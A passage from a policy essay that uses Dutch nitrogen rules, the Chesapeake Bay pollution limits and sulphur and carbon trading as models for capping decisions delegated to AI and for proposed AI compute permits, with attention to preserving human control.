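The government now wants to change both the target and the threshold. On 3 November 2026 it sent parliament a bill that would replace the legal targets based on critical deposition values with emission targets for agriculture, industry and transport, to be met by 2035. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) calls the critical deposition value a moving target that leaves people uncertain, and argues that each sector has more control over its own emissions. Farmers can change how much nitrogen their barns emit, but they can't control where the wind carries it. However, Nelson warns that governments which make it too easy to redefine what they are protecting risk a shifting baseline. A sector can also meet its emission target while a nearby bog still receives too much nitrogen.

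PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, projected in *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026) that more than half of the nitrogen-sensitive area would still exceed its critical value in 2035, though by much less than now. A Dutch law can't change the Habitats Directive, so authorities would still have to show, site by site, that other measures, such as raising groundwater levels, were preventing further decline. PBL also calculated that the planned measures would miss the agricultural target without a further 5–10% cut in farmers' production rights.

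The new exemption for small contributions should start on 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than planned, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij* (2026). It would help many of those who had reported projects under the PAS. The government has learned from 2019 and will not introduce the exemption until it has formally adopted the targets, the measures, the rules for zones around reserves and a way to stop regional increases. Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) describes these as hard conditions.

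But the measures still have to be carried out after they are adopted. The government won't first measure progress until early 2028, and provinces have until September 2028 to submit plans for the zones. About 180,000 hectares, a tenth of all farmland, need a new layout, and PBL considers the effort close to the limit of what is feasible in ten years. A judge could well ask again whether the benefits are certain. The government has set aside €20 billion. North Brabant, where the six original permits came from, still wants to reopen for new projects as soon as possible (Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Reactie provincie op verdere uitwerking stikstofplannen* (2026)).

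### One more AI system

Under an in-combination rule, a ministry that wanted another AI system would have to add its effects to those of every system already in use, and show that the total would not harm what the rule protects. It would first need a threshold like the critical deposition value. For the invented benefits office, this could be the minimum number of caseworkers who can still decide a difficult claim without software. Ecologists can compare fertilised plots of heath with unfertilised ones, but a ministry has no such experiments to help it work out whether the office needs 20 of these caseworkers or 60.

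The ministry could at least count its own systems and staff, but a private firm would have more trouble. An accountancy firm that replaces trainees with software knows how many it has replaced, but whether the country will have enough experienced auditors in fifteen years depends on what all the other firms do. A regulator would have to collect the figures from all firms and give every applicant the same running total, as AERIUS does for nitrogen.

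Copying the Dutch burden of proof in full would be dangerous. If a ministry had to remove all reasonable doubt about a system's effect on human control, it could approve almost nothing, not even software that helps auditors catch other software's mistakes. Judges could demand near-certainty about bogs because ecologists had given them a number to work with. For AI, a rule this strict makes sense only for a few functions that people can define and check, such as hearing benefit appeals.

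The ban on counting uncertain future benefits would be much easier to adopt. An office that wants to automate first-stage decisions may promise to train more staff to review them. Under the Dutch rule, it could not switch the software on until it had trained those staff and shown that they catch errors. A promise to adjust later if monitoring found a problem would not be enough, just as it wasn't for the PAS.

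The rulings on permits also suggest how offices might expand their use of AI under existing permissions without anyone noticing. Suppose a ministry may let software decide 1,000 claims a month but uses it for only 400. If it switches to a better model and sends it all 1,000, it more than doubles the number of claims that no person decides while staying within its permission. Updates raise a similar problem. The EU Court of Justice held that a recurring activity such as spreading manure counts as a single, already approved project only if its purpose, location and conditions stay the same. An AI system that changes every month might fail that test, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new review.

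Minor tools would still need an exemption, since no office can assess every spell checker. But the regulator could set aside a fixed share of the room under the limit for exempt tools and end the exemption once offices had used up that share, instead of lowering the threshold as the Dutch brake did.

### A limit that comes too late

Suppose parliament requires people to make at least half of the benefits office's original decisions, but passes the law after the 200 delegations, when people make only 37% of them. The office can't delegate anything more, however useful, until it has returned about 13% of the original decisions to people. If the limit covers the whole city, a housing office that has never bought an AI system can't buy one either. Dutch housebuilders likewise had to stop building because others had used up the limit, though they had contributed little to the overload themselves.

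The city could pay to reverse some of the delegations, as the Dutch state pays farmers to close. A farmer who takes the money can sell the cows, and the ammonia stops. But an office that cancels its software contract still has to find caseworkers, and some of the people who could have trained them may have retired. Managers who followed every rule would feel as badly treated as the farmers who had reported their barns, and claimants used to quick decisions might support the managers.

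Setting the limit early would avoid most of these costs, because nobody would have to give anything back. But legislators would have weaker evidence for where to set it, and if they tightened it later, they would face the Dutch complaint that the targets keep changing. They could reduce that problem by releasing only part of the allowance at first, and more only after offices had shown that their staff could still do the work.

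## Chesapeake Bay and pollution from many small sources

Dutch judges could stop a farmer from building a barn because the barn needed a permit, but American regulators have no such power over most of the farms that pollute Chesapeake Bay, a large estuary in Maryland and Virginia. Nitrogen and phosphorus from manure, fertiliser and sewage feed algae in the Bay. When the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen, leaving "dead zones" where fish and shellfish can't survive. Sediment, much of it soil that rain washes off the land, blocks the light that underwater grasses need.

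In 1983 three governors, the mayor of Washington and the head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised to deal with this pollution. Their targets had no legal force until 2010, when EPA set a limit on the total pollution entering the bay. It was the largest limit of its kind EPA had set. The agency can enforce it against sewage plants but has little power to enforce it against farms.

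### Pipes and fields

Under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, a factory or sewage plant that discharges through a pipe is a point source. It needs a permit, which can cap the nitrogen it releases. Manure that rain washes off a field doesn't pass through a pipe, so the field is a nonpoint, or diffuse, source. The Act forbids federal permit requirements for most farm runoff, and states rely mainly on advice and subsidies to reduce it, as Dennison, Easton and colleagues explain in *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2023), a review by the clean-up's scientific advisers.

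The boundary is partly a legal choice. Livestock operations above a certain size need permits. So do many cities' storm drains, even though they carry rain from thousands of roofs and streets.

If a waterway still fails its quality standards, the Act requires a total maximum daily load, or TMDL. This is the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standards. Officials divide it up with a simple equation:

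TMDL = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety

The wasteload allocations go to sources with permits. The load allocations cover diffuse sources and natural background, and the margin of safety is a reserve in case the science is wrong. Suppose a small lake can take 100 pounds of phosphorus. Officials might give 40 to a sewage plant and 50 to the surrounding farms and woods, and hold back 10. The plant's 40 pounds become a limit in its permit. For the farms, the state only has to offer "reasonable assurance" that they will stay within their share, so the allocations add up to 100 pounds even if the farms release more than that share.

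### The 2010 limits

EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010) called for cuts of 25% in nitrogen, 24% in phosphorus and 20% in sediment. The limits are annual, although TMDL stands for "total maximum daily load". They combine 92 smaller TMDLs, one for each section of the Bay and its tidal rivers. This table shows how EPA divided the limits, in millions of pounds a year.

| Jurisdiction | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Sediment |
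|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pennsylvania | 73.9 | 2.9 | 1,984 |
| Virginia | 53.4 | 5.4 | 2,579 |
| Maryland | 39.1 | 2.7 | 1,218 |
| New York | 8.8 | 0.6 | 293 |
| West Virginia | 5.5 | 0.6 | 311 |
| Delaware | 3.0 | 0.3 | 58 |
| District of Columbia | 2.3 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Total | 185.9 | 12.5 | 6,454 |

EPA allowed another 15.7 million pounds of nitrogen to fall from the air directly onto tidal water. It assigned the largest cuts to the river basins whose pollution did the Bay the most damage per pound, and gave credit for cuts already made. Each jurisdiction then wrote a plan that divided its share among sewage plants, farms, storm drains and other sectors. In some cases sources may trade parts of their allocations, as firms do in carbon markets.

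Only two of the seven first-draft plans could meet the nitrogen and phosphorus limits, and EPA found that none gave reasonable assurance that the planned reductions would happen. The jurisdictions improved their plans, and EPA filled the remaining gaps with "backstops". It cut the pollution allocation for New York's sewage plants. It also began counting half of the pollution from Pennsylvania's unpermitted urban stormwater, and three-quarters of the pollution from West Virginia's animal feeding operations, as if it came from permitted sources. This did not create any permits, but EPA was warning the owners that it might require them.

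EPA added that if Pennsylvania's farms fell behind, it might set stricter limits for the state's sewage plants. Because EPA had power over the plants, households would then pay for the farms' shortfall through their sewer bills.

The jurisdictions had to have 60% of the necessary measures in place by 2017 and all of them by 2025. From 2012 they also set two-year milestones, which EPA reviewed. EPA's *Evaluation of Pennsylvania's 2022-2023 and 2024-2025 Milestones* (2024), for example, notes that the state missed several of its targets for farm measures. EPA had already increased inspections and permit oversight there in April 2022, according to WaterWorld's *EPA evaluation finds Penn. Chesapeake Bay restoration plan lacking*.

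### Results at the deadline

The final estimates came out in August 2026. The Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership of states and federal agencies that runs the clean-up, reported in *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* that the jurisdictions had made 57% of the required cut in nitrogen, 90% of the cut in phosphorus and all of the cut in sediment. Nitrogen had fallen from 297.1 million pounds in 2009 to 252.7 million, against a revised goal of 219.5 million.

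Upgrades to sewage plants account for 64% of the nitrogen cuts since 2009 and 61% of the phosphorus cuts. Dennison and colleagues count a total nitrogen cut of 40 million pounds between 2009 and 2021, of which only 3.5 million came from diffuse sources. But the largest cuts between 2020 and 2025 came from farms and stormwater. Results also differ by state. Maryland reached 99% of its nitrogen goal, according to the Maryland Governor's Office (*Governor Moore Announces Maryland Achieves Nearly All of 2025 Chesapeake Bay Restoration*).

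The percentages depend heavily on the baseline. By 2021 the region had made 73% of the nitrogen cut it needed, measured from 1985, but only about 48% measured from 2009. The success with sediment is also less impressive than it looks, because revisions to the models and targets left the goal only about 1% below the estimate for 2009. EPA had asked for a 20% cut in 2010.

### Counting measures instead of nitrogen

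All these results come from a computer model called CAST. When a farmer plants a strip of trees beside a stream, the model estimates the pollution removed by multiplying the average runoff per acre by the number of acres and by the share of pollution that such strips usually remove. A state meets its obligation when the model calculates that the state has installed enough measures, even if the rivers are no cleaner.

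Because the model uses average farm losses, it can give a state too much credit when farmers volunteer. In an example from Dennison and colleagues, the average farm in an area loses 20 pounds of nitrogen per acre. A careful farmer who loses only 10 adopts a measure that halves the loss. The model credits the state with a reduction of 10 pounds per acre, but the stream receives only 5 pounds less. The same measure would cut a neighbour's loss from 30 pounds to 15, but the neighbour hasn't volunteered. Staff who promote these measures have little reason to pursue the neighbour, since both farms earn the state the same credit.

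In Maryland's Patuxent River, measured pollution closely matches the model. Sewage plants and other point sources produced about half of the river's nutrients in 1985 and have since cut their pollution by more than 80%. In the Choptank, another Maryland river, pollution comes almost entirely from diffuse sources. The model shows phosphorus falling there since 1985, but measurements show it rising since the mid-1990s.

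Models can also underestimate reductions in pollution. Pennsylvania planned a 43% cut in nitrogen in the Conestoga River. The model estimated a 26% cut, and a version adjusted for delays and other changes estimated 16%, but monitoring showed a 30% fall, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program.

Delay explains some of the mismatch. Groundwater can take more than 50 years to carry nitrogen from a field to a stream, so today's measurements partly reflect farming in the 1970s. Delay explains less of the mismatch for phosphorus, and Dennison and colleagues suspect that officials overestimate how well some measures work. For example, farmers who stop ploughing lose less soil, but more dissolved phosphorus may run off their fields.

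The Bay itself has barely improved. It met 26.5% of its water quality standards in 1985–87, 29.6% in 2018–20, and 29.4% in 2021–23, the last figure according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Chesapeake Bay Sees Nutrient Drop, Water Quality Steady* (2025). Warmer water has cancelled out between 6% and 34% of the benefit from nitrogen cuts, and the deepest water responds slowly. The Bay might well be worse without the cuts, but the model's percentages alone make it look much closer to recovery than it is.

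### Why sewage plants cut faster than farms

A sewage plant's operator can measure what leaves the pipe, and an inspector can compare the result with the permit. Nobody measures the pollution that leaves most fields, and officials don't know how much manure each farmer spreads or when.

One upgrade to a sewage plant might remove a million pounds of nitrogen, whereas the same cut from diffuse sources could mean treating tens of thousands of acres. A plant can also pass its costs on to customers and often gets state money, but a farmer who sells corn at the market price can't charge more to make up for land taken up by a strip of trees. The politics are also harder because Pennsylvania has the largest nitrogen allocation but no Bay shoreline, so its farmers bear costs while much of the benefit goes to people who fish and swim in other states.

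One argument for voluntary measures is that farms differ in soil, slope and crops, so a uniform rule would be wasteful on many of them. Another is that most measures cost farmers more than they bring in. Maryland's agriculture secretary, Kevin Atticks, describes each cover crop and protected stream as the farmer's own investment in the Bay. Some states also complain that the model misses measures farmers have already taken. Farmers long had little formal voice, and their advisory committee dates only from December 2024. Its chair, Bill Fink, wants practical knowledge from farms to shape policies that "support viable agriculture" (quoted in the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Executive Council Approves Revised Watershed Agreement*).

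Dennison and colleagues found that subsidies work well for measures that also help the farm, such as those that improve the soil, but pay too little for the ones that would cut the most pollution. They concluded that more money for the same programmes was unlikely to be enough. Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The nonpoint source challenge*, though both lead authors had also worked on the 2023 review. Farmers in the region have also added tens of millions of chickens since 2002, and the feed brings in nutrients that end up in manure. A strip of trees can slow those nutrients but doesn't remove them from the region.

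Pennsylvania offers the best recent evidence for the voluntary approach. Governor Josh Shapiro says the state cut nitrogen ten times more in the past five years than in the previous decade, and helped more than 2,000 farmers adopt conservation measures. But EPA was stepping up its inspections during the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subsidies from that of the threat of enforcement. Dennison and colleagues suggest combining the two by setting firm requirements for the worst sources, letting them choose how to comply, and providing public money to help. Sewage plants improved under much the same combination.

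In December 2025 the governors and their partners revised the Bay agreement to allow more time. The existing targets stay in place until 2030, when the partners will adopt new ones to meet by 2040. The BayNet's *Chesapeake Bay leaders approve cleanup plan they call achievable* points out that 2040 is 57 years after the first agreement. The TMDL is still a legal requirement. While the revision was in draft, members of Congress asked the partners to explain how the new dates related to the TMDL, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Elfreth.

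### Are AI developers pipes?

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and millions of organisations use them to make or prepare decisions. A regulator could issue permits to the developers and inspect them, as it can with sewage plants. It could not do the same for every dentist and estate agent who uses their products, any more than it could for every field.

An AI developer may be more like a fertiliser company than a sewage plant. A sewage plant discharges nitrogen directly into the river, whereas a developer sells a product to a customer, such as an insurer, who decides whether a person still reads each claim file. Bay officials collect figures on fertiliser sales but have to assume where farmers spread the fertiliser. Similarly, a developer could report how many requests came from insurers, but not whether the insurers' staff thought about the answers before approving them.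 A permit could require developers to build in a record of who approved what, but it could not make an insurer keep enough staff who know how to assess a claim.

Large users of AI, such as a tax agency or a national bank, are easier to regulate as point sources because they have records, managers and a known address. A regulator could require permits for users above a certain size, as environmental regulators do for livestock farms. Smaller users would remain diffuse sources.

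### A load equation for delegated decisions

The equation for a city might look like this:

Limit on delegated decisions = large users' allocations + small users' allocations + margin of safety

Suppose a city's organisations make a million decisions a year about people's benefits, loans, jobs and school places. The council wants people to keep making at least 600,000 of them, so AI can make up to 400,000. The council lets ten large organisations share 150,000 of these AI decisions and 20,000 small ones share 200,000, and it holds back the other 50,000.

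Once the council defines a delegated decision, it can fill in the large users' term from their records, but the small users' term is a guess. The council might estimate from a survey that each small firm delegates ten decisions a year, which exactly uses up their allocation. If the true average is 13, small firms delegate 260,000 decisions, and the city exceeds its limit by 10,000 even after using up the reserve. To restore the reserve, the council would have to cut the ten large organisations' allocation from 150,000 to 90,000, much as EPA threatened to make sewage plants compensate for farms.

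Some decisions would not appear in either term. Nelson points out that regulators also need data on unlawful and unregulated activity, and that people rarely report their own violations. If an employee secretly lets a chatbot rank job applicants, the employer's records won't show it, and a foreign recruitment website may be outside the council's jurisdiction. The margin of safety would therefore have to be generous. EPA set no separate reserve for nitrogen and relied on cautious assumptions in its models. Officials later discovered that they had missed millions of animals and some fertiliser sales. Counting them added millions of pounds of nitrogen to the estimates.

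The limit is the hardest number to justify. For the Bay, scientists worked out how much oxygen striped bass and other species need, then used models to calculate how much nitrogen the water could take. The council has no comparable science, so it can choose 400,000 but can't show that 500,000 would be dangerous. It would also need a better unit than a count of decisions.

The council would also struggle to check its estimates. Nitrogen from thousands of farms drains into shared rivers, so nine monitoring stations near the mouths of major rivers can cover about two-thirds of the nutrients that reach the Bay. There is no similar place to measure delegated decisions, but the council could inspect a random sample of small firms each year and ask staff to decide a few old cases without the software.

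Such tests would also help the council avoid paying for the wrong things. If it subsidised every firm that adopted a human-review policy, the first to apply would probably be firms that already reviewed their decisions carefully. It would do better to pay for results, such as each trainee who learns to decide cases unaided, and to look first for firms where nobody can do this.

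## Emissions trading and proposals for AI computing permits

EPA divided Chesapeake Bay's pollution limit among the states, but under cap-and-trade a government sets only the total. It issues permits that add up to that total, and polluters determine who makes the cuts by buying and selling the permits. Congress adopted the first large programme of this kind in 1990 to reduce acid rain. In 2026, researchers proposed similar markets for the computing power that AI depends on.

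### How sulphur trading worked

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls with rain and snow. American utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys to meet local air standards. The air near the plants improved, but the wind carried the gas tens or hundreds of miles away, as Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) recount in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*.

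In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress set out to cut yearly emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the continental United States, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year.

Each permit, called an allowance, let its holder emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. Power companies got almost all of them free. In the second phase, the government calculated each generating unit's allocation by multiplying the heat content of the fuel it had burned in 1985–87 by a target rate of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units, according to *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017). The government held back 2.8% of the allowances for yearly auctions, which make the price public and give new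 utilities a place to buy allowances (EPA, 2026).

A company without enough allowances could buy more, switch to lower-sulphur coal, run the plant less, or install a scrubber, a device that removes the gas from the smoke. A company with spare allowances could sell them or save them for later years, but no company could use future years' allowances early. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and nearly every company complied. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered paid a fine of $2,000 a ton, well above the highest price an allowance ever reached.

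A small example shows why trading saves money. Two plants emit 100 tonnes each, and the government wants to halve the total. The first plant can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne, and the second for $50. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the first spends $500 and the second $2,500, for a total of $3,000.

Now suppose the government gives each plant 50 allowances and lets them trade. The first plant cuts all 100 tonnes for $1,000 and sells its 50 allowances to the second for $30 each. The second plant cuts nothing and pays $1,500 instead of $2,500, while the first makes $500 after paying for its cuts. The payment only moves money between the two plants, so the cuts cost $1,000 in total. But all the remaining pollution now comes from the second plant, which is worse for the people who live near it.

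### Health, costs and hot spots

Power-plant emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 they had fallen to 5.1 million. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than various rules that set what each plant had to do. About a third of the early reductions happened because low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana became much cheaper to ship after Congress let railways set their own prices.

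The programme's largest benefit, which Congress hadn't expected, was better health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. Estimates of the total benefits run from $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and better health accounts for more than 95% of those benefits. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had hoped, though the amount of sulphate deposited by rain and snow in the eastern United States fell by 73% between 2000–02 and 2020–22, according to EPA (2024). Congress had set the cap without any credible estimate of the benefits, at roughly the point where further cuts would become much more expensive.

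Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that trading did not create significant "hot spots", places where pollution became dangerously concentrated. Chan and colleagues, however, estimate that trading increased health damage in 2002 by $2.1 billion, or 1.8% of the total, because it moved emissions from thinly populated areas in the West to crowded areas in the East. Their model compared actual emissions with those expected if every unit had kept to its own allowances, including those it withdrew from its bank.

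Chan and colleagues also estimate that the programme saved $200 million that year compared with a uniform standard. They warn against subtracting the savings and the damage estimate from one another, because the savings cover only 761 coal units and the damage covers every unit in the programme. Health damage was slightly lower with trading than it would have been under the uniform standard. But a ton of sulphur dioxide emitted upwind of a city does more harm than a ton emitted in a desert, and both require one allowance. Economists have suggested requiring more allowances per ton where more people would breathe the pollution.

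### How the market collapsed

Congress had written the cap into the statute, so EPA couldn't tighten it when researchers learned how harmful the particles were. In 2005 the agency instead tried a rule that would make plants in many eastern states surrender two extra allowances for every ton they emitted. Traders expected a shortage, which, along with hurricanes and broken railway tracks, pushed the price above $1,200 a ton.

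North Carolina and other opponents sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop pollution that prevents its neighbours from meeting air standards, and that unlimited trading across state lines couldn't ensure this. On 11 July 2008, a federal appeals court threw out the rule, and the allowance price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule allowed little trading between states. At EPA's yearly auctions, allowances sold for $36.20 in 2010 (EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*), $2.00 in 2011 (EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction*) and 56 cents in 2012.

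The air kept getting cleaner because other rules now forced the cuts. Coal plants emitted 96% less sulphur dioxide in 2023 than in 1995, according to Reilly (2026) in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. Their emissions then rose 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The 1990 cap does not prevent such a rise, because it allows more than twelve times that amount.

### Europe's carbon market

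The European Union opened its Emissions Trading System for carbon dioxide in 2005, and governments initially handed out too many allowances. Companies had little need to buy any, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The recession that followed left another large surplus. Regulators later tightened the cap and created a Market Stability Reserve, which withholds allowances from auction when too many are in circulation.

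Emissions covered by the EU carbon market are now about half their 2005 level and fell 1.3% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. The target for 2030 is a 62% cut. In April 2026, S&P Global analysts expected allowances to average about €70 a tonne over the next two quarters. Government subsidies for wind and solar power account for part of the reduction in emissions. Winters (2026) notes in *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law* that the market has influenced similar schemes from California to South Korea.

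Unlike EPA, European legislators can adjust their cap, but they can also loosen it. The cap now falls by 4.3% a year, and the rate will rise to 4.4% in 2028. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7% a year for 2031–35 and 1.7% for 2036–40 (Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026)). Companies would still get some free allowances after 2030, and the reserve would absorb surplus allowances at half the present rate. After a compromise text leaked in November, environmental groups warned that its concessions on free allowances and foreign carbon credits could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target (Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026)).

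### A price or a limit

Governments can also tax pollution. Under a tax, companies know what each tonne will cost, but nobody knows in advance how much they will emit. Under a cap, the total is known and the cost is not. The economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for choosing between them in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). It applies when regulators have to decide before they know how much the cuts will cost, and a simple version is:

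Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, measured in money. The letter *c* stands for how quickly the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as the cuts get deeper, and *b* for how quickly the damage from one more tonne rises as pollution increases. The variance σ² measures the regulators' uncertainty about costs. If *c* is larger than *b*, a tax is better, because a misplaced cap could force companies into very expensive cuts. If *b* is larger, a cap is better, because a tax set slightly too low could allow very damaging pollution.

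Suppose *c* is $2 and σ is $10. If *b* is $1, the tax is better by 100 × (2 − 1) / 8, or $12.50. If *b* is $6, the cap is better by $50.

A cap therefore seems best when damage rises sharply near a threshold, but that depends on how well people know where the threshold is. For example, a lake might lose fish worth $1 million once pollution passes a certain level. If ecologists know the level is somewhere between 100 and 105 tonnes, with every point equally likely, each tonne above 100 adds a 20% chance of losing the fish, or $200,000 in expected damage. Pollution below 100 tonnes does no such damage, so the obvious policy is a cap at 100.

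If they know only that the level is between 20 and 220 tonnes, each tonne in that range adds a 0.5% chance of losing the fish, or $5,000 in expected damage. Expected damage then rises at a constant rate, so *b* is zero across the range and a tax is better than a cap under the formula. A cap at 20 tonnes would be safe but might cost more than the fish are worth.

Nobody knows even roughly how much a society can delegate to AI before its people lose control, so Weitzman's formula gives little support for a cap. A better argument for a cap is that the loss of control might be irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The formula leaves this possibility out because it covers only a single period. A government that has set a tax too low can usually raise it the next year, but not if people have already lost the power to do so.

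The AI version of a pollution tax is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed in 2025 to tax the tokens that companies sell to users. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) call this idea promising because it penalises wasteful use. They are less keen on taxing data centres' electricity, which would also affect centres that run on clean energy and could push companies abroad. A token tax would raise money and might slightly slow the replacement of staff, but an employer who saves a whole salary by using AI could pay a modest tax and still replace the worker.

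### Permits for training AI

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Two proposals from 2026 would cap it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Joel Christoph, focuses on training. Christoph, whom the World Economic Forum describes as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that regulators have to judge a model's abilities subjectively but can count compute, because cloud companies already meter and bill for it.

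A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability, and then cap the total compute for those runs over a set period. Developers would need permits to use that compute, and could trade them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying. The regulator could auction the permits and use the money to pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

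In a hypothetical case, two developers each want to use 10 units of compute. Evaluators give the careful developer a multiplier of 0.5 and the careless one a multiplier of 2, so the careful developer needs 5 permits and the careless one needs 20. At $1 million a permit, the careless developer pays $15 million more.

But the multiplier also means that the cap doesn't fix the total amount of compute. If the regulator issues 100 permits, developers can use 50 units of compute when every multiplier is 2, and 200 units when every multiplier is 0.5. The limit then depends on the evaluators' judgement, the kind Christoph hoped to avoid by counting compute. Developers could also gain millions of dollars by finding lenient evaluators.

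Christoph admits that "compute is not harm", that carbon markets took years to get right, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on companies. He replies that bank regulators face similar problems when they require more capital for riskier loans, and that an imperfect price is better than none.

### Allowances for running AI

Bornstein and Bedi would limit inference, the computation a model does each time somebody uses it, but not training, because they think a cap on training would damage research. Their aims are to reduce AI's energy use and to help universities and small companies compete with the largest ones, and do not include preserving human control.

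Companies above a certain size would get free allowances each year under this formula:

A = O × B × C

*A* is the company's allowances, in units of power. *O* is its output, the number of FLOP it uses. *B* is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should take. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules or behaved like a monopolist. Companies could trade their allowances or bank them, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would otherwise move abroad.

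A company with an output of 1,000 units, a benchmark of 2 allowances per unit and an assistance factor of 1 gets 2,000 allowances. If its equipment needs only 1.6 per unit, it can produce the same output with 1,600 and sell 400. If it needs 2.5, it has to buy 500 more or cut its output to 800.

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would use less compute with trading. In their model, a company balances better performance against the cost of computing. Without trading, it uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) FLOP, where *a* is the cost of each FLOP and *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. With trading, each FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price *b*, so *a* becomes *a* + *b* and the company uses fewer FLOP. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, the company uses 10 FLOP without trading. An allowance price of 0.03 cuts that to 5.

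The mathematics is right, but a tax equal to the allowance price would have the same effect, because the model takes that price as given and the number of allowances a company receives doesn't appear in the answer. The model also treats a company's allocation as fixed, although under the formula the allocation rises with output. If the company in the example doubles its use of AI, it gets 4,000 allowances instead of 2,000. Total use could therefore keep growing unless the regulator lowered the benchmark or scaled everyone's allocation down to fit a fixed total.

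Critics could say that any such scheme would slow economic growth and help rival countries. Bornstein and Bedi take both objections seriously but answer that scarcity can encourage invention. After American export controls limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost.

More efficient AI could easily weaken human control, though. Google reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, yet AI's total emissions kept rising because people used AI more. An office that can process twice as many claims with the same allowances has less reason to keep its caseworkers.

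### Thresholds already in law

No government yet caps total compute, but some use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider has to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from hackers. The FLOP total includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and the Commission can change the threshold.

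President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the 10²⁶ threshold again in a frontier AI law it passed later that year.

A company that crosses one of these thresholds has to do more paperwork but may continue. The thresholds apply to each model separately, so ten models just below the threshold attract no extra attention, however much compute they use in total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as a first filter because regulators can estimate compute before training begins and check it afterwards, and because a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But it cautions that some dangerous biology models need very little compute.

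In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. They point out that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

### Equal compute, unequal harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the effect of a FLOP on human control depends on what the computation is used for. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁵ FLOP, one to train a model that designs proteins for new medicines and the other to train a model that replaces the people who decide on loans, benefits and job applications. A cap on compute treats the two developers alike.

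Replacing decision-makers may also take very little compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an average query. The invented city that wanted to limit delegated decisions made a million decisions a year, so one query for each would take 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.008% of the European threshold for training a single model. Even if every decision needed a thousand times as much, the total would be 8% of the threshold. A regulator could therefore cap compute tightly enough to halt the largest training runs and still leave more than enough for every benefits office in the country to delegate its decisions.

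*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a related reason to doubt compute as a measure of risk, since compute ignores how people distribute and use models. Christoph's multipliers could help if evaluators gave a higher one to the developer whose model replaces decision-makers. But many models can either assist decision-makers or replace them, and an evaluator who tests a model before its release can't know whether an insurer will use it to check its staff's work or to replace them. *Risk Tokens*, an investor's proposal on the forum LessWrong, would instead price each use of a model according to its risk. The price would then track the harm more closely, but someone would have to know what each customer was doing with the model.

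Which compute to limit also depends on the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that a regulator worried about catastrophe should free up compute for extra safety work by cutting what companies use for research, rather than by further rationing their customers' compute. For gradual disempowerment, the priorities could well be reversed, because the harm comes from what the customers do.

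### Cheaper, divided and copied models

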